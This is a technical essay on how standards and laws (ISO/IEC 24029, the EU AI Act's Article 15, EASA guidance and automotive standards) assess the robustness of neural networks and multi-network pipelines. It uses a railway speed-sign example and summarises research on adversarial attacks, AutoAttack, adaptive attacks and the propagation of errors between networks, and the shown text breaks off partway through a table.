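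ISO/IEC acknowledges that these methods are not sound but says they "can explore the entire input space". Sampling can reach any part of that space, but for images with thousands of pixels, it covers only a tiny fraction.

### Measures for comparing networks

The separability measure estimates how large a perturbation must be to change the network's decision. The method that ISO/IEC cites bases this estimate on how steeply the scores change near an input. If the correct class leads by a margin m, and that margin shrinks by at most L per unit of perturbation, no perturbation smaller than m/L can change the class. In the two-input network, m is 0.5 and L is 2, which gives the exact radius of 0.25.

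In a large network the slope varies from point to point, so the method uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the steepest slope, L, from a sample. If the sample misses the steepest part, the estimate of L is too low and the claimed radius is too large. Since no proof guarantees the radius, there is good reason to use it only for comparison and not as a certificate.

Curvature analysis assumes that the data lie on a smooth surface within the space of all possible inputs. The network maps this surface to another in the output space, and a less curved output surface is supposed to indicate a more robust network. Curvature is only loosely linked to robustness, because a small change in input can change the output a lot even when the function is a steep straight line, which has no curvature. Here too, ISO/IEC recommends the measure only for comparison.

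### Confidence is not robustness

The draft also suggests using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a network's output is. A classifier turns its scores z into probabilities p with the softmax function, and the entropy H follows from those:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ),   H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Entropy is low when the network assigns almost all the probability to one class. According to ISO/IEC, lower entropy across all predictions suggests greater robustness.

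A simple counterexample is to multiply all of a network's scores by 10. Their order stays the same, so the network makes the same prediction as before for every possible input, and its robustness is unchanged. But the entropy almost disappears:

```
scores  2,  1, 0  →  0.665, 0.245, 0.090        →  1.20 bits
scores 20, 10, 0  →  0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 →  0.0007 bits
```

When a network's output has low entropy, almost all the probability is on one class, but that class may be wrong. Low entropy is therefore not evidence of robustness, although entropy may help identify inputs that are difficult for a given network.

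In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a CIFAR-10 network by Matan Atzmon and colleagues. The network was extremely confident on the pictures it classified correctly, but Croce and Hein's attacks cut its accuracy from 81.3% to 40.2%.

Monte Carlo dropout, another of the draft's methods, runs the same input through the network several times with different random parts switched off. Low variance in the outputs shows that the answer is steady under those changes to the network, but it doesn't show what happens when the input changes.

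### Gradient attacks

Under the draft's two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness, the evaluator fixes a maximum perturbation, attacks the test inputs and reports the misclassification rate. ISO/IEC names two established attacks, the Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and Projected Gradient Descent (PGD). It also mentions mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal workings and is not a standard attack method.

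Both attacks use the gradient of the loss L, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability. The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. FGSM changes every value by the full limit ε in the harmful direction:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

PGD takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step takes a value past the limit, PGD moves it back.

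A weak attack makes a network look more robust than it is, because empirical robust accuracy includes images that the network would misclassify under a stronger attack.

The rescaling that lowers entropy can also disable PGD. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and the gradient of this loss is almost 0 when p is almost 1. If the scores are far enough apart, the computer rounds the gradient to exactly 0 and PGD has no direction to follow, which is an example of gradient masking. In Atzmon's network nearly all the gradient values were zero, and Croce and Hein made PGD far more effective just by dividing the scores by a constant.

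In 2018, Anish Athalye and colleagues discovered that many proposed defences relied on masking, which had misled many researchers. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) traces the current demand for standard tests to this discovery. In 2019, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published a checklist for evaluators, which *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) summarises as using diverse attacks, verifying that the attacks have converged, and adapting them to the defence.

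### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein found that even researchers who tried to follow the checklist could get the evaluation wrong. They built AutoAttack to automate as much of it as possible. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
- Auto-PGD with a loss that rescaling can't affect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
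- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the class.
- Square Attack, which changes the picture at random, keeps what works and uses no gradients.

The scale-invariant loss takes the correct class's score minus the next-highest score and divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 2 and the others score 1 and 0, the result is 1/2. Multiplying all three scores by 10 gives 10/20, which is the same value.

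A picture counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Croce and Hein's results for CIFAR-10 networks by four teams, led by Madry, Atzmon, Xiao and Zhang, show why one attack is not enough. The limit was about 8 steps, and the figures are percentages of pictures classified correctly:

| Network | No attack | Auto-PGD, usual loss | Auto-PGD, new loss | FAB | Square | All four | Developers' figure |
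|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.1 | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon | 81.3 | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Xiao | 79.3 | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| Zhang | 90.3 | 71.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 66.9 | 36.5 | 68.7 |

FAB, a gradient-based attack, did not make Xiao's network misclassify any images, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, succeeded on about three quarters of the images the network had classified correctly. When a gradient-free attack outperforms gradient-based ones, gradient masking is a likely cause. *Auto-ART* (2026), an automated testing framework, screens for masking partly by comparing the two types of attack.

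Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test 49 networks without random components. AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the developers had reported for all but one network, and the difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks.

The gap between PGD and AutoAttack results is smaller for recent networks, but it remains. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports both results for networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Under 100 steps of PGD, a wide residual network classifies 48.4% of 1,000 pictures correctly, and a small transformer 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the transformer leads by 43.1% to 42.4%. The transformer's lead is only seven pictures, so the safer conclusion is that PGD created most of the residual network's apparent advantage.

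### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack's settings are fixed and public, so a defence can do well against it without being robust. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined defences that give each real class a "dummy" partner. A speed-sign classifier with this defence would have a class "40" and a dummy class "40*". During training, the developers teach it to put attacked pictures of a 40 sign in "40*". In use, the software converts "40*" back to "40".

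An ordinary attack tries to push the score for "40" below some other score. The easiest one to raise is "40*", and the attack stops there even though the system still outputs the right answer. Yu and colleagues changed the goal, so that the attack lowers the scores of "40" and "40*" together until a different real class wins. For the defence with the largest gap, on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8 steps, the results were:

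| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.81% |
| PGD | 100 | 62.71% |
| AutoAttack | 4,900 | 58.61% |
| DAWA | 100 | 32.01% |
| DAWA, extended | 1,000 | 29.52% |

The new attack surpassed AutoAttack's final result after three steps, so AutoAttack was limited here by its objective rather than by computing time. Across three such defences and two image datasets, AutoAttack overestimated accuracy by at least 10 percentage points.

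Under the draft's threshold rule, an organisation that allowed a drop of 35 points under attack would pass this network after PGD (26 points) or AutoAttack (30 points) but fail it after the extended attack (59 points). The draft names PGD and does not mention adaptive attacks, so the organisation could comply with the clause and still pass the network.

An attacker can weaken some defences just by changing tactics. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes a defence called AAA-sine, which distorts the scores that an attacker sees so that progress looks like failure. An attacker who switches direction whenever progress stalls cuts the defended network's accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. For the same reason, evaluations of defences that combine several networks need attacks adapted to the combination.

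Adaptive attacks are hard to write into a standard because each one depends on the defence. RobustBench notes that they take a lot of time and "cannot be standardized by definition". It therefore uses AutoAttack by default and restricts the kinds of network it accepts. It also invites outside researchers to submit adaptive results, because it aims to show the best known estimate of each network's robustness. ISO/IEC could similarly require a fixed set of attacks as a minimum, along with a written account of what the evaluators tried against the particular defence.

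### Current results

The leading networks on RobustBench's four main tests, as listed in *VanillaBench* in July 2026, all use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training. The last column has the best ordinary network, with no training against attacks:

| Test | Limit | Accuracy after AutoAttack | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Best ordinary network, unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
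| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8 steps | 75.28% | 93.60% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ₂ | 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 8 steps | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4 steps | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

(The range of 27% to 64% for CIFAR-10 comes from a chart caption in VanillaBench, which conflicts with the 75.28% in its text.)

No network on the leaderboard is newer than 2024, so these figures may not reflect the best current methods. The two CIFAR-10 results are not comparable, because a limit of 0.5 in straight-line distance allows a much weaker attack than a limit of 8 steps on every colour value.

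Researchers use corruption benchmarks to measure robustness to natural changes. Hendrycks and Dietterich's ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. For each corruption, they add up a network's error rates over the five levels and divide by the total for AlexNet, an early image classifier. The average of these ratios over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, so a network with a value of 50% makes about half as many errors as AlexNet. RobustBench ranks networks by their plain accuracy on a similar set, CIFAR-10-C.

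ImageNet-C has become less informative as training sets have grown. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that images collected from the web already contain blur and compression faults, so a high score may only show that a network has seen such faults before. Scores on the older benchmarks are also close to the maximum. The paper introduces a replacement benchmark, also called LAION-C, with six new distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to networks trained on web-scale data. The best networks match or outperform the best human observers on it.

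Whether a test measures OOD robustness therefore depends on the network's training data. Computer-generated fog might be new to a speed-sign classifier trained only on clear railway pictures, but if its developers started from a network trained on billions of web images, the same test could mostly cover familiar conditions.

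## Whether standards and laws assess the network or the whole system

Before the railway's engineers can claim to comply with a standard, they have to establish whether it applies to the speed-sign classifier, the chain from camera image to speed limit, or the whole vehicle. The ISO/IEC standard on formal methods applies to individual networks, while the EU's AI Act applies to whole systems. Standards for aircraft and cars set requirements at several levels.

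### One network or an AI system

In the 2022 draft of Part 2, ISO/IEC defines stability, sensitivity and the domain in terms of "a neural network", in the singular. The draft has clauses on network architectures, types of formal method and stages of the life cycle, but none on networks that work together.

The draft describes a neural network as a kind of agent that senses its environment and acts on it. For the speed-sign classifier, the detector is part of that environment, because the classifier receives only the crops that the detector cuts from the camera image. An engineer could therefore include badly framed crops in the test conditions, but none of ISO/IEC's examples suggests this. Most are changes in lighting, weather or the position of a patient in a scanner. The example closest to a pipeline is noise that image-processing software adds to a medical scan.

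In the 2025 draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC switches between the network and the whole system. The scope is the robustness of neural networks, but according to the introduction, the focus is on "AI systems that comprise neural networks". Stability is a property of a network in Part 2, but in this draft it is an AI system's ability to give an unchanged output. The organisation has to check whether the networks' performance meets the thresholds, and if it does, the AI system counts as robust.

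Some of the draft's provisions only make sense for a whole system. For instance, it accepts handing control to an operator as a way to achieve robustness, and a network can't do that alone. Other provisions suit a single network, such as the separate rules for weights that stay fixed after deployment and weights that keep changing. No clause covers interactions between networks, so an organisation could defend applying the draft to either a single network or the whole system.

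### What each reading requires of a tester

If the assessment covers the whole system, the six railway networks and the code that joins them form one function that takes a camera image and outputs a speed limit. The tester needs complete camera images, with and without fog, and the correct speed limit for each. There is one domain and one set of thresholds. The test includes the crops that the detector actually produces. Proving robustness is harder, because the checker has to model the cropping and the choice of classifier as well as the networks. If the engineers retrain any of the six networks, they have to reassess the whole system.

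If each network is assessed separately, there are six domains and six sets of thresholds. The detector's domain consists of camera images, but the speed-sign classifier's domain consists of the crops the detector sends it. A new detector can therefore change the classifier's domain even if the classifier itself is unchanged. ISO/IEC requires an organisation to document changes in the domain when it re-evaluates a network. This requirement would cover the change if the engineers realise that the detector helps to define the classifier's domain.

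Engineers using the draft's two methods of identifying perturbations might not identify errors made by another network. In the top-down method, an engineer breaks the intended environment into conditions such as weather, lighting and type of road. Another network's errors are unlikely to appear on that list. In the bottom-up method, the engineer collects failures from the field and looks for new categories. This could reveal the badly framed crops, but only after some of them have caused failures.

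The two readings can also lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose that the detector and the speed-sign classifier are each 98% accurate in clear weather and 94% accurate in fog, and that their failures are independent:

```
clear weather:  0.98 × 0.98 = 96.0%
fog:            0.94 × 0.94 = 88.4%
```

If the threshold is a loss of 5 points, both networks pass because each loses 4, but the system fails because it loses 7.7. To keep the system's loss within 5 points, the engineers would have to limit each network's loss to about 2.6 points.

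An ensemble can produce the opposite result. Suppose three classifiers are each 98% accurate in clear weather, and in fog two of them fall to 96% and the third to 88%. The third fails because it loses 10 points. But if the classifiers' errors are independent, at least two of the three are still right on 98.9% of the signs, compared with 99.9% in clear weather, so the ensemble loses only about 1 point and passes.

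The draft lets the organisation base its thresholds on the use case, so it could choose 2.6 points for each network in the pipeline. But the draft provides no method for deriving the networks' limits from a limit on the system.

### Quality and testing standards for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, which defines the characteristics by which people judge an AI system. It places robustness under reliability. It uses "functional correctness" for what the draft of Part 3 calls performance, so robustness amounts to keeping the system functionally correct when conditions change. The model applies to the AI system but contains no test procedure. An engineer could use it to write the requirement "the system shall be robust to fog" but would need another document to find out how to test that.

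The ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, covers test procedures. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed the series as under development in July 2026, along with a new edition of ISO/IEC 25059. The title of the current edition of 25059, from 2023, includes "Quality model", which the new edition changes to "Quality models".

The railway's engineers could use these documents together, taking the definition of robustness from 25059, the general approach to testing from 42119, and specific methods for neural networks from 24029. But the titles don't show whether the new texts include tests of how networks interact, and ISO charges for its standards.

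### Article 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act puts its main technical requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components of regulated products. *Article 15*, as given on the European Commission's page, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults within the system or its environment, particularly those arising from interaction with people or other systems.

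The Act's definition of an AI system does not settle whether a detector and five classifiers are one system or six. This matters less for robustness than it might, because the Article covers both faults within a system and faults that arise from its interaction with other systems. A badly framed crop is a fault within the system if the detector and classifiers count as one, and an interaction fault if two companies supply them as separate systems. By covering both, the Article goes further than the ISO/IEC drafts.

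Article 15 is much weaker on measurement. It sets no metric, threshold or test, and leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Without these, a provider (the company that puts the system on the market) could report six component scores and argue that the level was appropriate.

The Article lists redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve robustness. A second detector is one example. If each detector misses 5% of signs in fog and the failures are independent, both miss the same sign 0.25% of the time. If both fail in the same patches of thick fog, both miss the same 5% of signs and the second detector adds nothing. Testing each detector separately gives the same scores in both cases. The Article doesn't require a provider to show that the backup fails on different inputs, although a convincing case for redundancy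 would have to show this.

The EU AI Act covers attacks in a separate paragraph, under cybersecurity. ISO/IEC's draft treats resistance to attackers as part of robustness, so the same test result can belong under different headings in the two documents. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, set out to bridge this kind of gap between legal terms and machine-learning research.

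The paragraph requires the system to be resilient, so attacking the whole chain fits the text better than attacking each network separately. A provider might still conclude that separate attacks are enough, because the paragraph describes adversarial examples as inputs designed to make "the AI model" err. Testing each network separately would miss an attack that moves the detector's frame a little, so that the detection still counts as correct but the classifier misreads the crop.

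### Documents and suppliers

The clearest references to combined components are in the rules on technical documentation. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists what a provider must document, including how software components "build on or feed into each other", how the system interacts with other AI systems, the metrics for robustness, and signed test reports. An inspector will know from this file that the detector feeds the classifier, but Annex IV doesn't specifically require a test of that connection.

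A provider who buys networks from other companies also needs information from them. Under Article 25, as amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the provider and the supplier must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. If the railway's detector was published under such a licence, its developers have no obligation to the provider under this rule.

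The Omnibus also created a list of codes for the types of AI that an assessment body is competent to check. The list has codes for systems that process images, text or sound, and one for emerging technologies such as agentic AI. A pipeline of image networks would presumably fall under the image code, because no code specifically covers combinations of networks.

### When the duties apply

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union postponed it, partly because the supporting standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I.

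A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully on sale before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. If a company replaces the detector in a multi-network system but keeps the five classifiers, most of the system is unchanged, but every classifier receives different inputs. The Omnibus doesn't address whether this counts as a significant change.

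Article 15 does not apply directly to trains, cars or aircraft, because they come under the product laws in Section B of Annex I, for which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission has to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for those sectors, so the railway's engineers would be subject to the content of Article 15 only through railway rules. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B as well and gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to make equivalent requirements apply through the machinery rules.

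### The missing European standard on robustness

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Harmonised standards are therefore the most likely place for a provider to find out what "appropriate" robustness means.

The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to develop standards for high-risk AI systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026). They missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The only harmonised standard so far, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026 and covers quality management. The rest are still in development.

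The standard on robustness is at an early stage. In May 2025 the plan was to cover accuracy and robustness together in Part 2 of the EN 18229 series, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of DIN, the German standards body. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page now lists accuracy as Part 4, and DIN lists robustness as Part 5, a project that began on 4 August 2026 and has no draft. Part 2 appears to have become a standard on transparency, but DIN still lists it under the old title, and a guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, refers readers to Part 2 for robustness.

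Article 15 first applies 16 months after the start of work on Part 5, whereas an International Standard takes three years on average to develop. CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to let AI standards skip the final formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. They would then address comments from the enquiry in the next version. They call this measure exceptional and temporary, so it may not apply to Part 5. If it does, the first edition of Part 5 could be published with known defects.

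Another draft, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, covers adversarial examples. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* page records that the draft went to enquiry on 7 May 2026. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* page describes it as covering ways to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on high-risk AI systems. A provider may end up testing the same pipeline under two standards, one for conditions such as fog and the other for attacks.

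A general standard may also leave *robustness* vague. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspects of performance should stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand, and where it operates. The planned standards apply across all sectors and lack this detail, so the paper proposes several layers of standards that take account of context, which it says is determined by the use case, the data and the model. For a pipeline, it would be sensible to add how the networks are arranged, since some of the perturbations the classifier faces come from the detector. Part 5 has no draft yet, so its committee could still include this.

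Meanwhile, a provider must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation and list any other standards it has applied. It can cite ISO/IEC 24029 there, but doing so does not create a presumption of compliance.

### Aircraft and road vehicles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out a procedure for dividing an AI-based system into subsystems, "constituents" and models. A constituent is a bounded set of hardware and software that contains at least one machine-learning model.

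The process starts with the safety assessment of the whole system, from which engineers derive requirements for each constituent. They define the conditions under which the constituent must work and trace these to the operating conditions of the system. They then train the model, check its stability and its robustness in adverse conditions, and verify the constituent and then the integrated system. For the railway system, engineers would start with a limit on missed speed signs and divide it between the detector and the classifiers, as in the calculation that gave 2.6 points each.

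EASA's definition allows a constituent to contain several models, so engineers can put the detector and the classifiers in one constituent and verify them together. They can also make each network a separate constituent and address the interaction during system integration. SAE ARP6983/EUROCAE ED-324, a joint text on developing aircraft products that use machine learning, also uses constituents.

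ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise in cars when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can work as designed and still miss a pedestrian against a low sun. Engineers look for conditions that trigger such hazards, trace them to weaknesses in the specification or performance of individual elements, and judge the remaining risk for the whole vehicle. They test sensing and decision-making separately, then test the integrated system. This method suits a badly framed crop well, because the weakness lies in one element and the hazard appears after another element. But it treats learned components the same as any others.

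ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI in vehicles. Engineers derive safety requirements for the AI system from those of the larger system that contains it, then refine them for the AI system's components. The scope includes interactions with AI outside the vehicle if they affect the vehicle's safety.

The table compares the frameworks. "On sale" marks an answer that the freely available material does not give.

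| Framework | Object tested | Method | Numerical threshold | Provision for several networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Neural network | Formal proof | None | None in the 2022 draft |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3, draft | Network or AI system | Statistical tests | None; the organisation sets it | None |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | AI system | None; defines qualities | On sale | On sale |
| ISO/IEC 42119 | AI, according to the title | On sale | On sale | On sale |
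| AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI system | None | None | Faults from interaction; redundancy |
| EN 18229-5 | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet | No draft yet |
| EASA concept paper | Model, constituent and system | Verification at each level | None for robustness | Several models in one constituent |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Constituent | On sale | On sale | On sale |
| ISO 21448 | Elements and vehicle | Scenario analysis and tests | The manufacturer sets it | Integrated test, not specific to AI |
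| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI system and its components | Requirements at each level | On sale | Interaction with AI outside the vehicle |

### The case for leaving composition to systems engineers

There are good reasons to keep a standard on neural networks narrow. Engineers have long built dependable systems from imperfect parts, and networks are only some of those parts, along with sensors, brakes, ordinary software and people. How to combine component results depends on how the components are arranged and on the consequences of a failure, which a general standard can't anticipate. A narrow standard also lets a supplier test a classifier once and sell it to many customers with the same report. Rules in an AI standard on how to combine components could also conflict with existing sector rules. The European Union cited overlap with the machinery rules as a reason for moving AI in machines to sector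 law.

The weak point is the interface between the networks. A company that sells a power converter can state the input voltage it needs, and a customer can measure whether the supply stays within that range. The equivalent specification for the speed-sign classifier is "crops like those this detector produces in fog", which nobody can reduce to a few numbers. Systems engineers have methods for failures with a common cause, but they need to know which failures coincide, and two overall accuracy figures don't show that.

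Leaving composition to systems engineers is therefore reasonable only if the component reports contain the information the engineers need. For a pipeline, the reports need to include at least the results of a test on inputs from the preceding network, and results for each picture in a shared test set, so that an engineer can see where both networks fail. Neither depends on a general theory of how robustness combines. The draft of Part 3 does not explicitly call for either, but a provider of a high-risk system can write both into the supplier agreements that Article 25 requires.

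## Pipelines: how an error passes from one network to the next

For a camera image x, the railway's pipeline computes g(f(x)), where f is the detector and g is the speed-sign classifier. An engineer who tests g alone usually uses clean crops or adds fog, blur or noise to them. In use, fog affects f first, and g receives whatever f produces, which may be a crop that is off-centre or too tight, a crop of the wrong object, or no crop at all.

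This mismatch between test inputs and real ones is also common in research on self-driving cars. Their software typically detects other road users, tracks them from frame to frame, predicts where they will go and plans a path. According to the survey *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025), benchmarks for the prediction step usually supply curated perception results, and performance can drop significantly with real perception errors. *Motion Prediction Performance Analysis for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) tested prediction networks on inputs with artificial tracking noise and on the output of a real tracker. It concluded that careful tracking considerably improves predictions but that a tracker can also hinder them.

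### The composition bound

A proof about g can carry over to the pipeline if f does not magnify changes too much. Suppose that for all inputs x and x',

||f(x') − f(x)|| ≤ L · ||x' − x||.

The smallest L for which this holds is called the Lipschitz constant of f. Suppose also that a checker has certified g to radius r at f(x), so that g gives the same answer for every input within r of f(x). If x' is within r/L of x, then f(x') is within L × r/L = r of f(x), and g's answer does not change. The pipeline is therefore robust for every perturbation of size

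ε ≤ r / L.

With L = 10 and r = 0.2, r/L is 0.02. The bound on f and the certificate for g must measure distance at the interface the same way.

Zeng, Su and Huang prove this result for a single network cut into two halves in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders* (2021). Their printed theorem attaches L to the second half, but the proof correctly uses the first. They certify the second half by randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to an input many times and takes a majority vote of the outputs, and then convert the certified radius to a radius around the original image. They build the first half from layers that preserve distances, so L is 1 and the radius doesn't shrink. Certifying a CIFAR-10 picture took about 8 seconds instead of 12, because the noisy copies pass through only the second half. The railway's engineers could train a new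 detector with such layers, but for a detector they already own, L is unknown and probably large.

An easy way to get an upper bound on L is to multiply the constants of the individual layers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with known constants, warn that the product is usually far too pessimistic. Multiplying the constants of whole networks has the same drawback:

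```
f(x1, x2) = (10·x1, x2/10)
g(u, v)   = (u/10, 10·v)
```

Each function has a constant of 10, which gives a product of 100. But g exactly undoes f, so the pipeline returns its input unchanged and has a constant of 1. The product is far too high because f magnifies x1, while g is sensitive to the other value. A report that gives only one number for each network doesn't show which value each network is sensitive to.

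### Information lost at the interface

Intervals lose the relationships between quantities passed from one network to the next, just as they do inside a single network. Suppose f(x) = (x, x) feeds into g(u, v) = u − v, so the pipeline always outputs 0. Analysing f alone for x in [−1, 1] gives u and v each in [−1, 1]. Analysing g on those intervals then gives an output in [−2, 2]. The intervals for u and v are as tight as possible, but they don't record that u and v are always equal.

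Something similar can happen with the detector's frames. Suppose that under a certain perturbation the left edge of a frame lies between pixels 100 and 110 and the right edge between 140 and 150. If the whole frame slides sideways, its width stays 40 pixels. The two intervals alone allow any width from 30 to 50, so a checker would have to prove that g can read crops that f never produces. If that proof fails, the pipeline may still be robust.

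The tighter methods that checkers use inside one network can avoid some of this loss. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) proposes assume-guarantee contracts for driving systems. These have the same problem, because a contract stands in for the network and can omit links between the network's outputs.

### What two pass rates imply

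In the earlier fog example, the detector and the classifier each passed 95% of their tests, and the system could pass up to 95% if their failures overlapped. The worst case is that the two never fail on the same sign, which leaves 90%. In general, if two networks have pass rates a and b on the same cases and the system needs both, the range is

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ system pass rate ≤ min(a, b).

Longer pipelines have wider ranges: with five networks at 95% each, the system could pass as few as 75% of the cases.

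"The same cases" is a strict condition. It requires the engineers to test g on the crop that f produced for each case. If they tested g on a separate collection of crops, its 95% places no limit on how often it fails on f's crops, and the system's pass rate could be anything from 0% to 95%. To get the figure they need, they have to run g on f's own crops and measure q, the share of f's successful detections that g then reads correctly:

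system pass rate = 0.95 × q

If q is 70%, for example, the system passes only 66.5% of cases.

The 95% upper limit assumes the system can't recover when f fails. If f misses a sign in one video frame but finds it in the next, the system may still read the speed limit in time, and can then score higher than either network does on single frames.

### When the next network's input disappears

The composition bound needs a finite L, and many interfaces don't have one. A detector gives each possible object a confidence score, and ordinary software discards those below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, a drop from 0.501 to 0.499 removes the crop, so the classifier doesn't run. Brau and colleagues point out that a classifier's label also jumps, from one class to another at a boundary. The label therefore can't have a Lipschitz constant, even if the scores behind it do. In the railway system,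 a tiny change in a score can send a sign to the wrong classifier.

An engineer can still use the bound by first proving that none of these decisions changes. The calculation is the same as for the margin between two classes. If an object's score is 0.1 above the threshold and changes by at most 20 per unit of perturbation, the object stays on the list for every perturbation smaller than 0.1/20 = 0.005. If the rest of the pipeline is robust up to 0.02, the whole pipeline is certified only below 0.005. The engineer has to check every candidate object, including those below the threshold, because a score that rises above it would add a nonexistent sign to the list.

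Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, compared missing objects with misplaced ones in simulation. A car had to cross an intersection without traffic lights while other vehicles drove across its path. The researchers altered the list of vehicles on its way to the car's controller, and counted collisions in 18,356 runs, of which 8,695 had no injected error:

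| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injected error |
|---|---|
| Missed detections | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Positions drift by angle | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicles | 2.23 |
| Delay | 1.81 |
| Positions drift in a straight line | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Without injected errors, about one run in 100 ended in a collision. Removing vehicles from the list was the most dangerous error, but angular drift more than doubled the odds of a collision even though it leaves every vehicle on the list. The ranking depends partly on how large the researchers made each error. They used a deliberately simple controller and a model of perception instead of a real detector, so the experiment tests the interface rather than any particular network.

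### Trackers and attacks on detection

A tracker follows each object from frame to frame, so it can fill in missing detections. In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) examined how this affects attacks on the detector. The tracker they studied starts following an object after the detector has found it in H frames, and drops it after R frames without a match. For video at 30 frames per second, common settings are H = 6 and R = 60.

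To make a car disappear from the tracker's output, an attacker therefore has to hide it from the detector for 60 frames in a row. If the frames were independent, an attack that worked on 90% of them would succeed 0.2% of the time (0.9^60), and one that worked on 98% would succeed 30% of the time. A 90% attack success rate in a component test greatly overstates the danger from this attack.

The tracker also allows another attack, which Jia and colleagues call tracker hijacking. The attacker erases the car's box and adds a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the car and infers that the car is moving sideways. Even after the attack stops, the false track can last for R frames, or two seconds, and the real car is missing from the output until the detector has found it in H more frames. On 20 video clips, attacking three consecutive frames succeeded almost every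 time, whereas attacks on the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time. Three bad frames would hardly affect a detector's average score, so the component test understates this danger.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, extended the comparison to the whole car. They printed stop signs with published attack patterns, filmed them from 45 metres down to 4 metres, and recorded how often several detectors missed the sign at each distance. They then simulated a car with a tracker, planner and controller, and deleted detections at those rates. The five combinations of attack and detector had average success rates of 5% to 71%, but none made the car run the stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 miles per hour.

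Distance explains the result. At 30 miles per hour the car needs about 15 metres to stop. Under one attack with an average success rate of 53%, the detector still found the sign in 90% of the frames between 15 and 20 metres, and the tracker continued to follow it. The 71% figure is also inflated because it averages over nine distance bands, including five beyond 20 metres where the detector did not find the unaltered sign either. By the same measure, an unaltered stop sign would have a "success rate" of 66%.

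Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to work at the distances that matter for braking. The table gives one speed for each detector, all from the YOLO family, with ten runs per violation rate:

| Detector and speed | Attack | Average success against the detector | Runs in which the car ran the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
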